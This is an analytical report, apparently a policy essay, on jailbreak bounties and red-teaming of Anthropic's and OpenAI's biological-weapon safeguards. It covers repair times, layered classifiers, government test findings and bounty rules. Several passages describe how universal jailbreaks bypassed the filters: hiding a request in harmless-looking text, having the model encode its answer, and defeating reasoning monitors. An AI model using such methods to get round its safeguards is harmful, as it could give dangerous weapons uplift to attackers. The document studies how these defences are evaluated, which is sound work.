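Anthropic had to show that its safeguards met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. It declined to set a numerical target because there are no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk. Instead, it set out to identify the most likely ways that AI could help someone build such a weapon and to put significant obstacles in their way. The company wrote that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. It understood the standard as meant to change that.

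The likeliest route, in Anthropic's view, starts with an internet search. A novice looks for a jailbreak, finds one that works on nearly every question without spoiling the answers, and relies on it for weeks. Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to be publicly available on one day out of every five to ten, or less. It gave these reasons:

- Finding one takes skill and a lot of time.
- Few people have a motive to try, because the filters block only a narrow set of topics and legitimate users can apply for exemptions.
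- The bounty, further red-teaming and hired monitors of forums and black markets would probably alert the company when one appeared.
- Staff could usually repair the filters quickly.
- Repairs against one kind of attack often help against others, so the filters should get stronger over time.

Anthropic did not publish a calculation behind the estimate, but its implications are easy to work out. Suppose that an effective jailbreak becomes public every I days on average, and that each one works for R days before Anthropic has repaired the filters. If these periods do not overlap, the share of days with a working public jailbreak is:

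share = R / I

The table shows how rarely new jailbreaks would have to appear for the estimate to hold.

| Days each jailbreak works (R) | Interval for one day in five | Interval for one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 10 days |
| 4 | 20 days | 40 days |
| 10 | 50 days | 100 days |
| 30 | 150 days | 300 days |

Anthropic could therefore tolerate a new public jailbreak every week or so if it fixed each one within a day. If fixes took ten days, it could tolerate only about four to seven a year. It planned to treat any output filter outage that let harmful answers through as similar to a period with an unfixed public jailbreak, but worse.

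By this reasoning, a jailbreak found through the bounty was mostly good news, because the participant reported it privately and fixing it closed off a method that someone else might have posted later. A universal jailbreak reported just before launch needed a fix, but it was a reason to delay release only if it suggested that such jailbreaks were much easier to find, or much harder to fix, than Anthropic had assumed.

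By this estimate, an eight-week project would include, on average, about six to eleven days with a working public jailbreak. A novice who needs advice after every failed attempt would spend most of the project waiting, but one day of access may be enough if he can save up his questions, because he could ask dozens in an afternoon. Anthropic's case for release therefore depends heavily on its assumption that novices need guidance spread over weeks or months.

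Anthropic also considered attackers who do not wait for a public jailbreak. An attacker might find one himself, but he would have to do so well before bounty participants, other red-teamers and people who post jailbreaks online. Another might buy one on the black market, but the seller would have to avoid every buyer who might report it for the reward, and the purchase would risk detection. Anthropic thought both cases unlikely, but this holds only while enough skilled people are looking for jailbreaks and reporting them, which is hard to check without knowing how many took part. The company judged other routes unlikely too, including stealing the model's weights, abusing a trusted customer's exemption and asking apparently harmless questions, but a jailbreak bounty does little to test the first two.

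### How the case fits the policy

Anthropic's policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous information from the model. Anyone with an internet connection can do that on a day when a good universal jailbreak is public. If such days make up 10% to 20% of the year, "highly unlikely" understates the risk.

Anthropic could answer that intermittent access is not consistent over a project lasting months. It could also say that the criterion covers only information that greatly increases an attacker's abilities, and that jailbroken answers are often poor. The uplift trial supports this for one jailbreak. But the company conceded in a footnote to the safeguards report that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak degrades the answers enough to no longer count as highly effective.

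Other parts of the policy support Anthropic's position more clearly. One criterion requires the company to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, which would make little sense if every jailbreak already breached the standard. Anthropic made this point and noted that the policy calls for "proportional" and "iterative" measures. It argued that extremely restrictive safeguards could have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits and divert effort from other safety work.

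The policy's change log is harder to reconcile with this reading. Anthropic wrote in the October 2024 entry that it still required "passing intensive red-teaming" for any system open to the general public. A reader could reasonably conclude that a system fails if a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak shortly before release. Under the reading Anthropic adopted in May 2025, the system can still pass if the company can repair the flaw.

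This reading is more workable, since skilled people have eventually beaten every version of these filters that faced enough testing. But it gives outsiders less to check than a result they can understand, such as "one person got all the questions answered", because they cannot easily verify how fast a company will respond to the next jailbreak. In May 2025, Anthropic's evidence for its speed came largely from an experiment.

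The safeguards report suggests that a jailbreak might have been a disqualifying result if it took little skill to find, did not degrade the model's answers and was hard to fix. Anthropic did not make this a rule. It listed steps it might take if jailbreaks became too common or too hard to fix, such as running larger filters or adding ones that examine the model's internal workings. It described these steps as examples, not commitments.

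### Four days to repair a flaw

Anthropic estimated that a high-quality universal jailbreak takes about 50 hours to find. At that rate, someone who got access on 14 May would have had to work ten hours a day to finish by 18 May. New participants were therefore most likely to report their best work at the end of the bounty, four days before the launch.

Training a new filter would have taken only a small part of that time. In the rapid-response experiment on attacks from the 2024 bounty, Anthropic built and evaluated a filter in under three hours, though deploying it could take days. The experiment cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

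But the retrained filter refused more harmless questions. On the biology questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, wrongful refusals rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believed that it could probably reverse this by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology, which would add work before launch. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic added that the method works less well on attacks unlike those in the training data. The experiment also used a fixed set of past attacks, so it does not show how long a repair would hold against an attacker who keeps changing approach.

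Anthropic estimated that repairs would take one to ten days. If repair times were spread evenly over that range, about four in ten flaws reported on 18 May would have been fixed by 22 May. Anthropic did not publish the real distribution, and it would presumably have worked faster in the week of a launch. It could also have adjusted the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules until a patch was ready. It had proposed this stopgap in October 2024, in plans it called non-binding.

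If Anthropic had repaired the filters after the bounty closed, customers would also have received a version that the participants had never attacked. Anthropic could have rerun its automated tests, but the participants would have had no chance to check whether a small change to the jailbreak method defeated the patch.

The formal decision also took time, because the executives had to judge the safeguards report and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company went ahead. Anthropic did not publish the dates of these steps. The executives either decided before 18 May, without the bounty's final results, or waited and had very little time to study them.

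Anthropic could not have fixed a fundamental weakness between 18 and 22 May, because that would have required a new kind of defence.

### Whether the launch date could have moved

Anthropic chose the day of its conference well before it announced the bounty. On 3 April, Anthropic (2025) invited developers to its first developer conference, in San Francisco on 22 May. According to the event's website, Anthropic (2025) offered 500 places, asked for applications by 10 April and promised replies by 17 April. By mid-May, attendees had presumably booked their travel. The invitation mentioned the company's "product roadmap" but no new model, so it establishes the date of the conference but not a planned date for Opus 4. Still, Anthropic released Opus 4, its strongest model, on the day of the conference, and had most likely planned to.

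There are also signs of a coordinated announcement. Earlier in May, while Anthropic was finalising its safety measures, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Perrigo that the company did not want to affect customers and was trying to prepare in advance. On launch day, TIME published its article early, took it down and then put it back up. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely noted a three-hour gap between the article's time stamp and its return, and suspected a mix-up over time zones. This suggests that TIME had agreed to publish at a particular hour, but such agreements are routine, and this one may have been made only days before.

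On 31 March, as the launch approached, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Lovely objected that the company had originally promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company had a defined process for making changes, including board approval.

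On 14 May, the day it announced the bounty, Anthropic also narrowed ASL-3's requirement for protecting model weights from theft. The requirement's exclusion, previously limited to "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", now covered all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it eight days before launching the first model under the standard. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the company adjusted the requirement to suit the schedule.

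Anthropic gave another reason, which was that many people were more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and this was the danger it had in mind. That argument makes the filters more important, and the company did not announce looser requirements for them. The change therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to revise its safety policy shortly before a launch, but not that it would have done so to excuse a bad result in the bounty.

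There is better evidence that a disastrous bounty result could have mattered. Anthropic listed the bounty among the measures that met its red-teaming requirement, so executives could hardly have ignored such a result without weakening their case that the requirement had been met. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. Its teams were already building ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, because it wanted them ready in time and expected to improve them through repeated testing. The company would have had less reason to start early if it saw its policy as a formality. Starting early also made a conflict between the safeguards and the launch date less likely.

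Anthropic called its decision to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3 proactive, and had not established that the model crossed the danger threshold. It still could not have skipped the safeguards if they performed badly, because its policy required ASL-3 for any model it could not clear. Further tests might have cleared Opus 4, but Anthropic was still evaluating it at launch.

Anthropic could have held its conference for 500 people without releasing Opus 4 as planned. In the system card for both new models, it assigned Claude Sonnet 4 to ASL-2, and NBC DFW also reported that the company saw no need for tighter controls on that model. Sonnet 4 had made only modest gains on weapons-related tests, while Opus 4 did much better at tasks such as planning how to acquire a virus. Anthropic could have presented Sonnet 4 on 22 May and kept Opus 4 back. It could also have released Opus 4 and passed dangerous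 biology questions to a weaker model, an interim measure that the policy allowed. Both options would have disappointed customers.

The conference date was almost certainly fixed, but a very bad bounty result could probably still have kept Opus 4 out of the conference. By Anthropic's standards, the jailbreaks people found were not close to that bad, because the company believed it could fix all of them. The bounty led to better filters but did not change the launch date. Because the bounty had no pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how much worse the findings would have had to be to change it.

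On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invite-only bounty on Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or other public forums, if the jailbreaks concerned biological threats. Results from then on came too late for the launch decision, but they could still have led Anthropic to withdraw the model. The policy committed the company to withdraw Opus 4 and replace it with a less dangerous model if the safeguards no longer met the standard and interim measures could not make up the difference. The company expected this would rarely be necessary.

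## ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: private tests before launch, bounties after it, July to September 2025

Anthropic closed its bounty four days before it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI, by contrast, let bounty participants start only after it had released each model, ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August. Before the launches, hired specialists, FAR.AI and government testers attacked both models' safeguards in private.

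OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for deployment. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had come close to the High threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

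Anyone who got past the safeguards would have gained a capable but unreliable assistant. SecureBio gave a helpful-only version ten questions that required tracking down obscure literature. It answered four, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. Seven biosafety experts spent three to five hours each with the same version. They rated its knowledge close to a specialist's but found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

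### The safeguards under attack

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and to give no detailed, actionable help with dual-use biology, meaning legitimate research that could also help someone create a biological threat. Two filters ran on all of the product's traffic and checked users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers. The first, a fast classifier, flagged material about biology. A slower reasoning model then determined which category of OpenAI's list of biological threats the flagged answer belonged to, and whether the user could see it. Software and human reviewers also looked for accounts that were trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI banned such users and said it might report extreme cases to the police.

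OpenAI tested each layer separately:

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates | Safe answer in 87.9% of cases (77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model) |
| Model training | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | Safe answer in 96.9% of cases (90.5% for o4-mini) |
| Topic classifier | A sample resembling real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology-related material |
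| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version | Caught 83.8% of dangerous material |

About a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged in its test was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false positives to catch more harmful content.

If the layers failed independently of one another, the chance that a difficult prompt would get a dangerous answer through all of them would be:

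0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024

That is about one attempt in 42. The figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI used different material for each test. It also understates the risk from a skilled attacker, who looks for a disguise that defeats every layer at once. A universal jailbreak makes the layers fail together, so the only good way to test for one is to let people attack the whole system.

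### Hired specialists and FAR.AI

The 16 red-teamers OpenAI hired for ChatGPT agent tested it through a pre-release version of its web interface, with early versions of the filters in place. They sent in 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they thought were safe but wanted OpenAI to look at, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Of these 179 submissions, 16 had rubric scores above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. Before launch, OpenAI changed its moderation or the product in response, or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

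OpenAI did not say how many of the 16 submissions fell into each group. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a patch changed the product and a ruling that the content was acceptable did not. OpenAI acknowledged that experts disagree about what to restrict in dual-use biology. It listed these grey areas among the remaining risks but considered them tolerable because its policy leaned towards refusing too much. The 16 submissions are also not a count of universal jailbreaks, since red-teamers could combine several conversations in one submission and chose which rubric to work on.

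FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in its 40 hours, each of which overcame some layers but not all. It also pointed out that the safeguards relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that an attacker who defeated this monitoring might defeat much of the system. FAR.AI still thought this approach was better than checking only the final answer, because monitoring the reasoning can take the model's intent into account. It concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

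### Seven universal attacks from government testing

The government testers got further, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds of attacks and repairs. They began with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards, but OpenAI could later reproduce all seven attacks in early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them all, but wrote in the system card, published on launch day, that it "will share our updated system with them for further testing". The testers had apparently not yet attacked the final version when customers received it. Anthropic had faced the same problem with any repair it made after 18 May.

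OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), published on 12 September, describes the testing in more detail. UK AISI started testing in May and continued through both launches, meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. It had inside information and versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and it could have individual safeguards switched off to study the others. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts, so the testers could continue after attempts that would get an ordinary user banned.

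UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policy and retrained parts of its classifiers. It also kept a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to test later versions of its monitors. Testing the complete product was especially useful because UK AISI found configuration errors that let users enter or extract malicious content without triggering moderation. OpenAI would not have found such errors by testing a classifier alone. Anthropic's 2024 bounty similarly exposed a programming error outside the classifiers.

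CAISI also had early access to prototypes for biological testing, but the findings OpenAI described in September concern cybersecurity. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that, combined with an attack on the model itself, could let an outsider take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI found the flaws at least partly by attacking the released product, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI can evidently repair a live system quickly, though a jailbreak that requires retraining a classifier may take longer to fix than an ordinary software flaw.

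### Trials with novices and account bans

OpenAI also measured how much the guarded product helped novices. After a trial run with experienced red-teamers who had no background in biosafety, a contractor recruited people trained in science or engineering but not in biology. Participants had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent. They then took two 60-minute quizzes about producing biological agents, one with ordinary internet resources and one with ChatGPT agent as well. These were the average scores, with 95% confidence intervals:

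| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| A plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, defined as a gain of 0.6 standard deviations. Its tests for a larger gain gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99, so a gain that large is unlikely, though the evidence against it is borderline for the toxin quiz. A smaller gain remains possible. If the two groups are independent, the published margins for the toxin quiz put the difference at 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +15.

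OpenAI relied on this trial when it argued that users were unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from many individually harmless answers. A 60-minute quiz is a poor test of that danger, which involves gathering information over many sessions. Unlike Anthropic in its own trial, OpenAI did not give the novices a working jailbreak, so the results apply to people who face intact safeguards and have no special skill at getting around them.

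OpenAI separately tested its account bans by sending two days of red-teamers' traffic through its enforcement system. Everyone active on those days ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is good evidence that OpenAI would notice someone who openly works on a jailbreak day after day. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would notice a careful attacker who spreads a few disguised questions over several accounts, although OpenAI said it also had measures against people who come back under new accounts.

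### A full bypass before GPT-5

In FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), its chief executive, Adam Gleave, wrote that the organisation had fully bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, which act during a conversation. It had not managed to do this with ChatGPT agent. Gleave still considered GPT-5's safeguards stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. OpenAI mitigated the flaw before deployment, and FAR.AI planned to publish more after a disclosure period.

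This is the most serious finding known from either round of private tests, and it came early enough for OpenAI to fix the flaw before launch. Gleave did not say how long before 7 August FAR.AI found the bypass, how many hours it took, or whether his team attacked the repaired system, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had weeks to spare or nearly missed its launch date. He presented the episode as an example of the process working as it should, with testers finding flaws and companies fixing them before release. He also wrote that many of the problems FAR.AI finds still have no technical solution.

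According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of intensive testing, finding a universal attack on the full moderation system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI inferred that it would probably catch a malicious user through monitoring and ban them before they found such an attack.

The account also implies that UK AISI could still find universal attacks at that stage, although OpenAI had made them harder to find. The flags protect much less against people who use a jailbreak later than against the person who develops it, because someone who copies a finished prompt from a forum skips the failed attempts that would have exposed him. The inference therefore holds for attackers who work alone, but OpenAI has to find and block the jailbreaks that people share.

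OpenAI said its other stress tests of the biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. This total would be more informative if OpenAI had also reported the hours and the number of universal attacks found for each campaign. If testers had needed 50 hours per attack in May and 500 in August, for example, outsiders would have strong evidence that the safeguards had improved.

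### The bounty in the case for launch

OpenAI acknowledged in the ChatGPT agent system card that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after deployment. It considered the risk low enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who looked for biological content might lose their accounts, and the company expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and respond to them through its bounty and rapid remediation programme.

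The bounty had no results when OpenAI decided to launch, but OpenAI used its existence as a reason to accept a risk that the private tests could not rule out. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May, but it also had findings from a bounty on the filters it was about to deploy.

The remediation programme drew on the bounty, monitoring of social media and other outside sites, and signs of jailbreaks in real traffic. A dedicated team would check that each reported method worked and had got past the filters. It would then patch the automated systems, update the policy and tests where necessary, and decide whether to retrain the model. OpenAI did not publish a deadline for any of these steps. In judging the launch, the speed of repair matters as much as the bounty, because a report does not protect anyone until OpenAI acts on it.

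### Dates and rules

| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 17 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Applications open | 17 July | 25 August |
| Applications close | 29 July | 15 September |
| Testing begins | 29 July | 16 September |
| Days from launch to testing | 12 | 40 |

In both announcements, OpenAI said it had already deployed the model and gave no closing date for the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the application form, confirms that the second programme accepted applications from 25 August. OpenAI dated its public announcement 5 September, so anyone who learned of the bounty from it had about ten days to apply.

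The 40-day delay is long by the standards of OpenAI's own threat model, in which an attacker has to question the model for weeks or months. If a universal jailbreak existed on 7 August, an attacker could have used it for almost six weeks before OpenAI let any bounty participant look for it. During that time, OpenAI depended on the private testers and its other sources of reports.

Testing for the first bounty began nine days before GPT-5 came out. Only attacks on ChatGPT agent counted, but a method that worked there might have revealed a weakness in GPT-5 too. The first bounty could therefore have influenced the second launch, but there was hardly time. If a universal jailbreak takes about 50 hours to find, as Anthropic estimated, an entrant who started on the first day and worked six hours a day would have finished on the ninth, too late for OpenAI to fix the weakness before launch.

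In both programmes, the $25,000 prize required a single prompt that got all ten questions answered. If a prompt works on each question with the same probability q, independently of the others, it works on all ten with probability q¹⁰. A prompt that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore get all ten answered about 35% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would do so about 11% of the time. Either prompt would be very useful to an attacker, who can ask again after a refusal. OpenAI did not announce how many attempts an entrant had, or how detailed an answer needed to be.

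The system card describes the aim a little more loosely, as getting through a "ladder" of steps with one jailbreak strategy. The announcement's rule requires one prompt, so a strategy that the attacker adapts slightly for each question might fit the system card's description but break the rule. The $10,000 prize for a team that used several prompts covers some of these cases.

The rule against triggering moderation, which OpenAI added for GPT-5, makes sense in light of UK AISI's experience. A jailbreak that triggers moderation every time gives OpenAI a chance to ban the user and fix the flaw, so one that goes undetected is more dangerous over a project that lasts months. But the rule also disqualifies a prompt that gets all ten questions answered and triggers moderation only afterwards, even though the attacker would already have the answers if staff took a day to respond. OpenAI could still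 reward such a finding as a partial success.

### No published results

OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of either bounty. There are no public figures for how many people entered, how many hours they worked or how many questions they got answered, and OpenAI has not announced that it paid either prize. Participants have not published their own accounts either, which is unsurprising because they signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering their findings.

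The silence doesn't show that the safeguards held. Nobody may have found a universal jailbreak, or somebody may have found one that OpenAI fixed and paid for in confidence, or too few people may have taken part for the result to mean much. The second explanation is slightly more likely given the silence, because a company has more reason to announce that its safeguards held than that they failed. But this is weak evidence, since OpenAI had imposed secrecy before it knew the outcome.

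### How much secrecy is necessary

The case for an NDA is strong for methods and answers. The answers could be dangerous, and even a patched method may help someone find a new one. Participants also need to share these details with OpenAI without worrying that another entrant will leak them.

None of this applies to totals. Anthropic published the number of reports from its 2024 bounty and how many questions each method got answered, without giving attackers usable instructions. OpenAI disclosed that government testers had found seven universal attacks before the launch of ChatGPT agent. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for the detail of the ChatGPT agent system card and for its extensive external red-teaming. If OpenAI could safely publish the number of attacks that privileged testers found,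 it could presumably do the same for bounty participants.

News of a success might encourage others to look for the same flaw, which is a reason to delay disclosure until OpenAI has repaired it. For GPT-5, FAR.AI disclosed that a full bypass had occurred and held back the details for a time, which is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI announced no date after which bounty participants could disclose even that a bypass had occurred, and it kept the NDA in its 2026 programme for GPT-5.6.

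The NDA also excludes researchers who are unwilling to sign it, and some independent researchers depend on publishing their work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI later opened a public bounty for other safety problems, but it did not cover jailbreaks, and OpenAI left those involving biological risks to periodic private campaigns. Researchers who want to be paid for a biological jailbreak therefore have to accept OpenAI's terms or sell it to someone else.

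### Paying only the first finder

OpenAI limited each of its two main prizes to the first success. The limit keeps the cost predictable and gives entrants a reason to report a jailbreak before somebody else does. It also removes the temptation to pass a winning prompt to friends so that each can claim the money.

The drawback is that an entrant's expected reward falls as more people join. Suppose that n equally skilled people take part and that each has a chance p of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and each is equally likely to be first. Leaving aside the smaller awards, each entrant can expect:

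expected prize = $25,000 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n

With p at 20%, the figures are as follows:

| Entrants | Expected prize if only the first finder is paid | Expected prize if every finder is paid | Expected total cost of paying every finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,230 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 20 | $1,240 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 50 | $500 | $5,000 | $250,000 |

With 20 entrants each working 50 hours, the reward averages about $25 an hour, which is low for people with these skills. Some will take part anyway out of curiosity, concern or a wish to build their reputation, though the NDA limits how much a success can help with that. An invite-only programme with few entrants reduces the problem but also brings in fewer new ideas.

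Paying only once also gives OpenAI less information about how many flaws remain, which can be estimated from the overlap between two independent searches. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear in both sets, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Suppose one team finds seven universal jailbreaks and another finds five. If four are the same, there are probably about nine in all, and the teams have already found eight. If only one is the same, the estimate is 35, and most are still unknown. Easy flaws tend to turn up in both searches, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate. A company can make this calculation only if later finders report their findings, including duplicates, and OpenAI's rules promised them nothing for doing so.

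Under a better rule, OpenAI would pay the full prize for each distinct method and a small fixed sum for a duplicate, up to an overall limit. The limit would keep the cost predictable, and the small payment for duplicates would make sharing a winning prompt less profitable. Anthropic did something similar after the fact in February 2025, when it paid two successful entrants who had not won an advertised prize. OpenAI could have used its discretionary awards in the same way, but it described them as awards for partial successes. In its April 2026 bounty on GPT-5.5, OpenAI still offered $25,000 only to the first finder, and it no longer listed the $10,000 prize.

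### Whether the bounty had to wait

The best argument for starting a bounty after launch is that participants attack the product people use. Anthropic's May bounty lacked that advantage because it used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Opus 4. The configuration errors that UK AISI found also show how important it can be to test the complete product. In an early bounty on an unfinished version, participants could spend their time on flaws that would have disappeared anyway.

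OpenAI had already given 16 red-teamers a pre-release version of the ChatGPT agent interface, and it could have given vetted bounty participants the same access under an NDA. More people would then have known about an unannounced product, and OpenAI would have had to keep that version stable long enough for them to test it. Those inconveniences are small compared with the chance to learn of a universal jailbreak before the public had access to the model.

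OpenAI did not publicly explain why bounty testing began 12 days after the launch of ChatGPT agent and 40 days after the launch of GPT-5. Wanting to test the real product doesn't explain the delays, because OpenAI could have vetted applicants earlier and let them begin on launch day. Anthropic moved its participants to Opus 4 on the day it released the model. For GPT-5, OpenAI could have started with the people it had approved for ChatGPT agent only weeks before.

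OpenAI's remaining defence is that it runs both models on its own servers, so it can tighten the filters for everyone at once after launch. That makes a late bounty far more useful than it would be for a model whose weights anyone can download. A late repair does little against an expert who needs only a single session. But a repair after 12 days would probably come early enough to stop most of a project by a novice who keeps returning for advice. That is much less certain after 40 days.

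## Standing bounty programmes, late 2025 to the end of 2026

Each of OpenAI's 2025 bounties began with a new round of applications, and participants started testing 12 and 40 days after the model launches. A permanent programme can avoid that delay because the company has already vetted participants when the next model comes out. By July 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had one. But because a permanent programme never ends, it produces no final result that the company could wait for before launching a model.

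### Anthropic's open-ended bounty

When Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, it said it already ran an invite-only programme with HackerOne that paid for reports of safety problems in its public models. The contests that followed, up to May 2025, focused on filters that were not yet in use. The current programme covers released models again, but pays only for universal jailbreaks.

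According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a set of rules dated 16 March, the company has four aims:

- find universal jailbreaks in deployed systems that have ASL-3 protections
- assess continuously how well its safeguards work
- test whether its monitoring systems detect such flaws
- give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

Researchers can apply to Anthropic's programme at any time and, once accepted, report jailbreaks at any time. They get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of the company's most advanced released model with its current filters. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. A second researcher who uses a different method can therefore earn the full reward, which OpenAI's 2025 rules did not allow.

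The bounty pays only for biology jailbreaks, although the filters also cover chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic sends reports of ordinary security flaws, such as misconfigured systems, to a separate channel. Such flaws can be hard to separate from jailbreaks, because infrastructure bugs can themselves create effective jailbreaks, as Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming.

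Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but may not describe any jailbreak without permission, even one Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish everything participants submit.

Participants normally attack the model and filters already in use, so a new model comes into scope on launch day at the earliest. But Anthropic "occasionally" runs targeted tests of filters it hopes to launch later. In the standing programmes, only these tests can produce results before a release, though the separate bounty before Claude Fable 5 could also do so.

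### Filters that read both sides of a conversation

When Claude Opus 4 launched, its filters checked prompts and answers separately. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around them. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

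Both attacks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model even less.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then reads the model's answer together with it. A disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the request to disguise it. This classifier used about 50% more compute than the separate pair, so Anthropic put a lighter one in front of it. The lighter classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the heavier one. It can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

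In the final version, the low-compute filter is a linear probe, which uses the numbers the guarded model computes internally as it generates text. At each token t, the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score, z_t. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the numbers. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

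Training such a probe is awkward because each example has only one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to judge it halfway through. A harmful exchange often opens harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for judging that opening correctly. Anthropic therefore averages the scores over 16 tokens, written z̄_t, and minimises this weighted penalty:

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

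Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, σ turns a score into a probability, and BCE is the same penalty for wrong estimates that Anthropic used for its 2025 filters. The sum in the denominator runs over all token positions s. The constant τ, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so a harmless opening to a harmful exchange adds little to the penalty. A high-scoring token in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight, which is appropriate when a single false alarm can cut off the answer.

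If the probe's score passes a threshold, a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the filter's. Combining them works well because their mistakes tend to overlap less than those of two separate filters.

### How much the red-teaming shows

Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of filters by their high-risk vulnerabilities, the attacks that got more than five of eight questions answered at half detail:

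| Filters | Model guarded | Red-teaming queries | High-risk finds | Finds per million queries | Running cost (first row = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filters | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
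| Probe and filter | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because there were so few finds. The oldest filter had 13 and the newest had one. If the two were equally strong, the newest would still have had at most one of those 14 about 15% of the time, given how many queries each received. Pooling the three newer versions gives better evidence, with 8 finds in 993,000 queries against the oldest filter's 13 in 695,000. A gap that large in the newer versions' favour would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. But this calculation treats every query as an independent attempt, and a few skilled people probably account for most of the finds.

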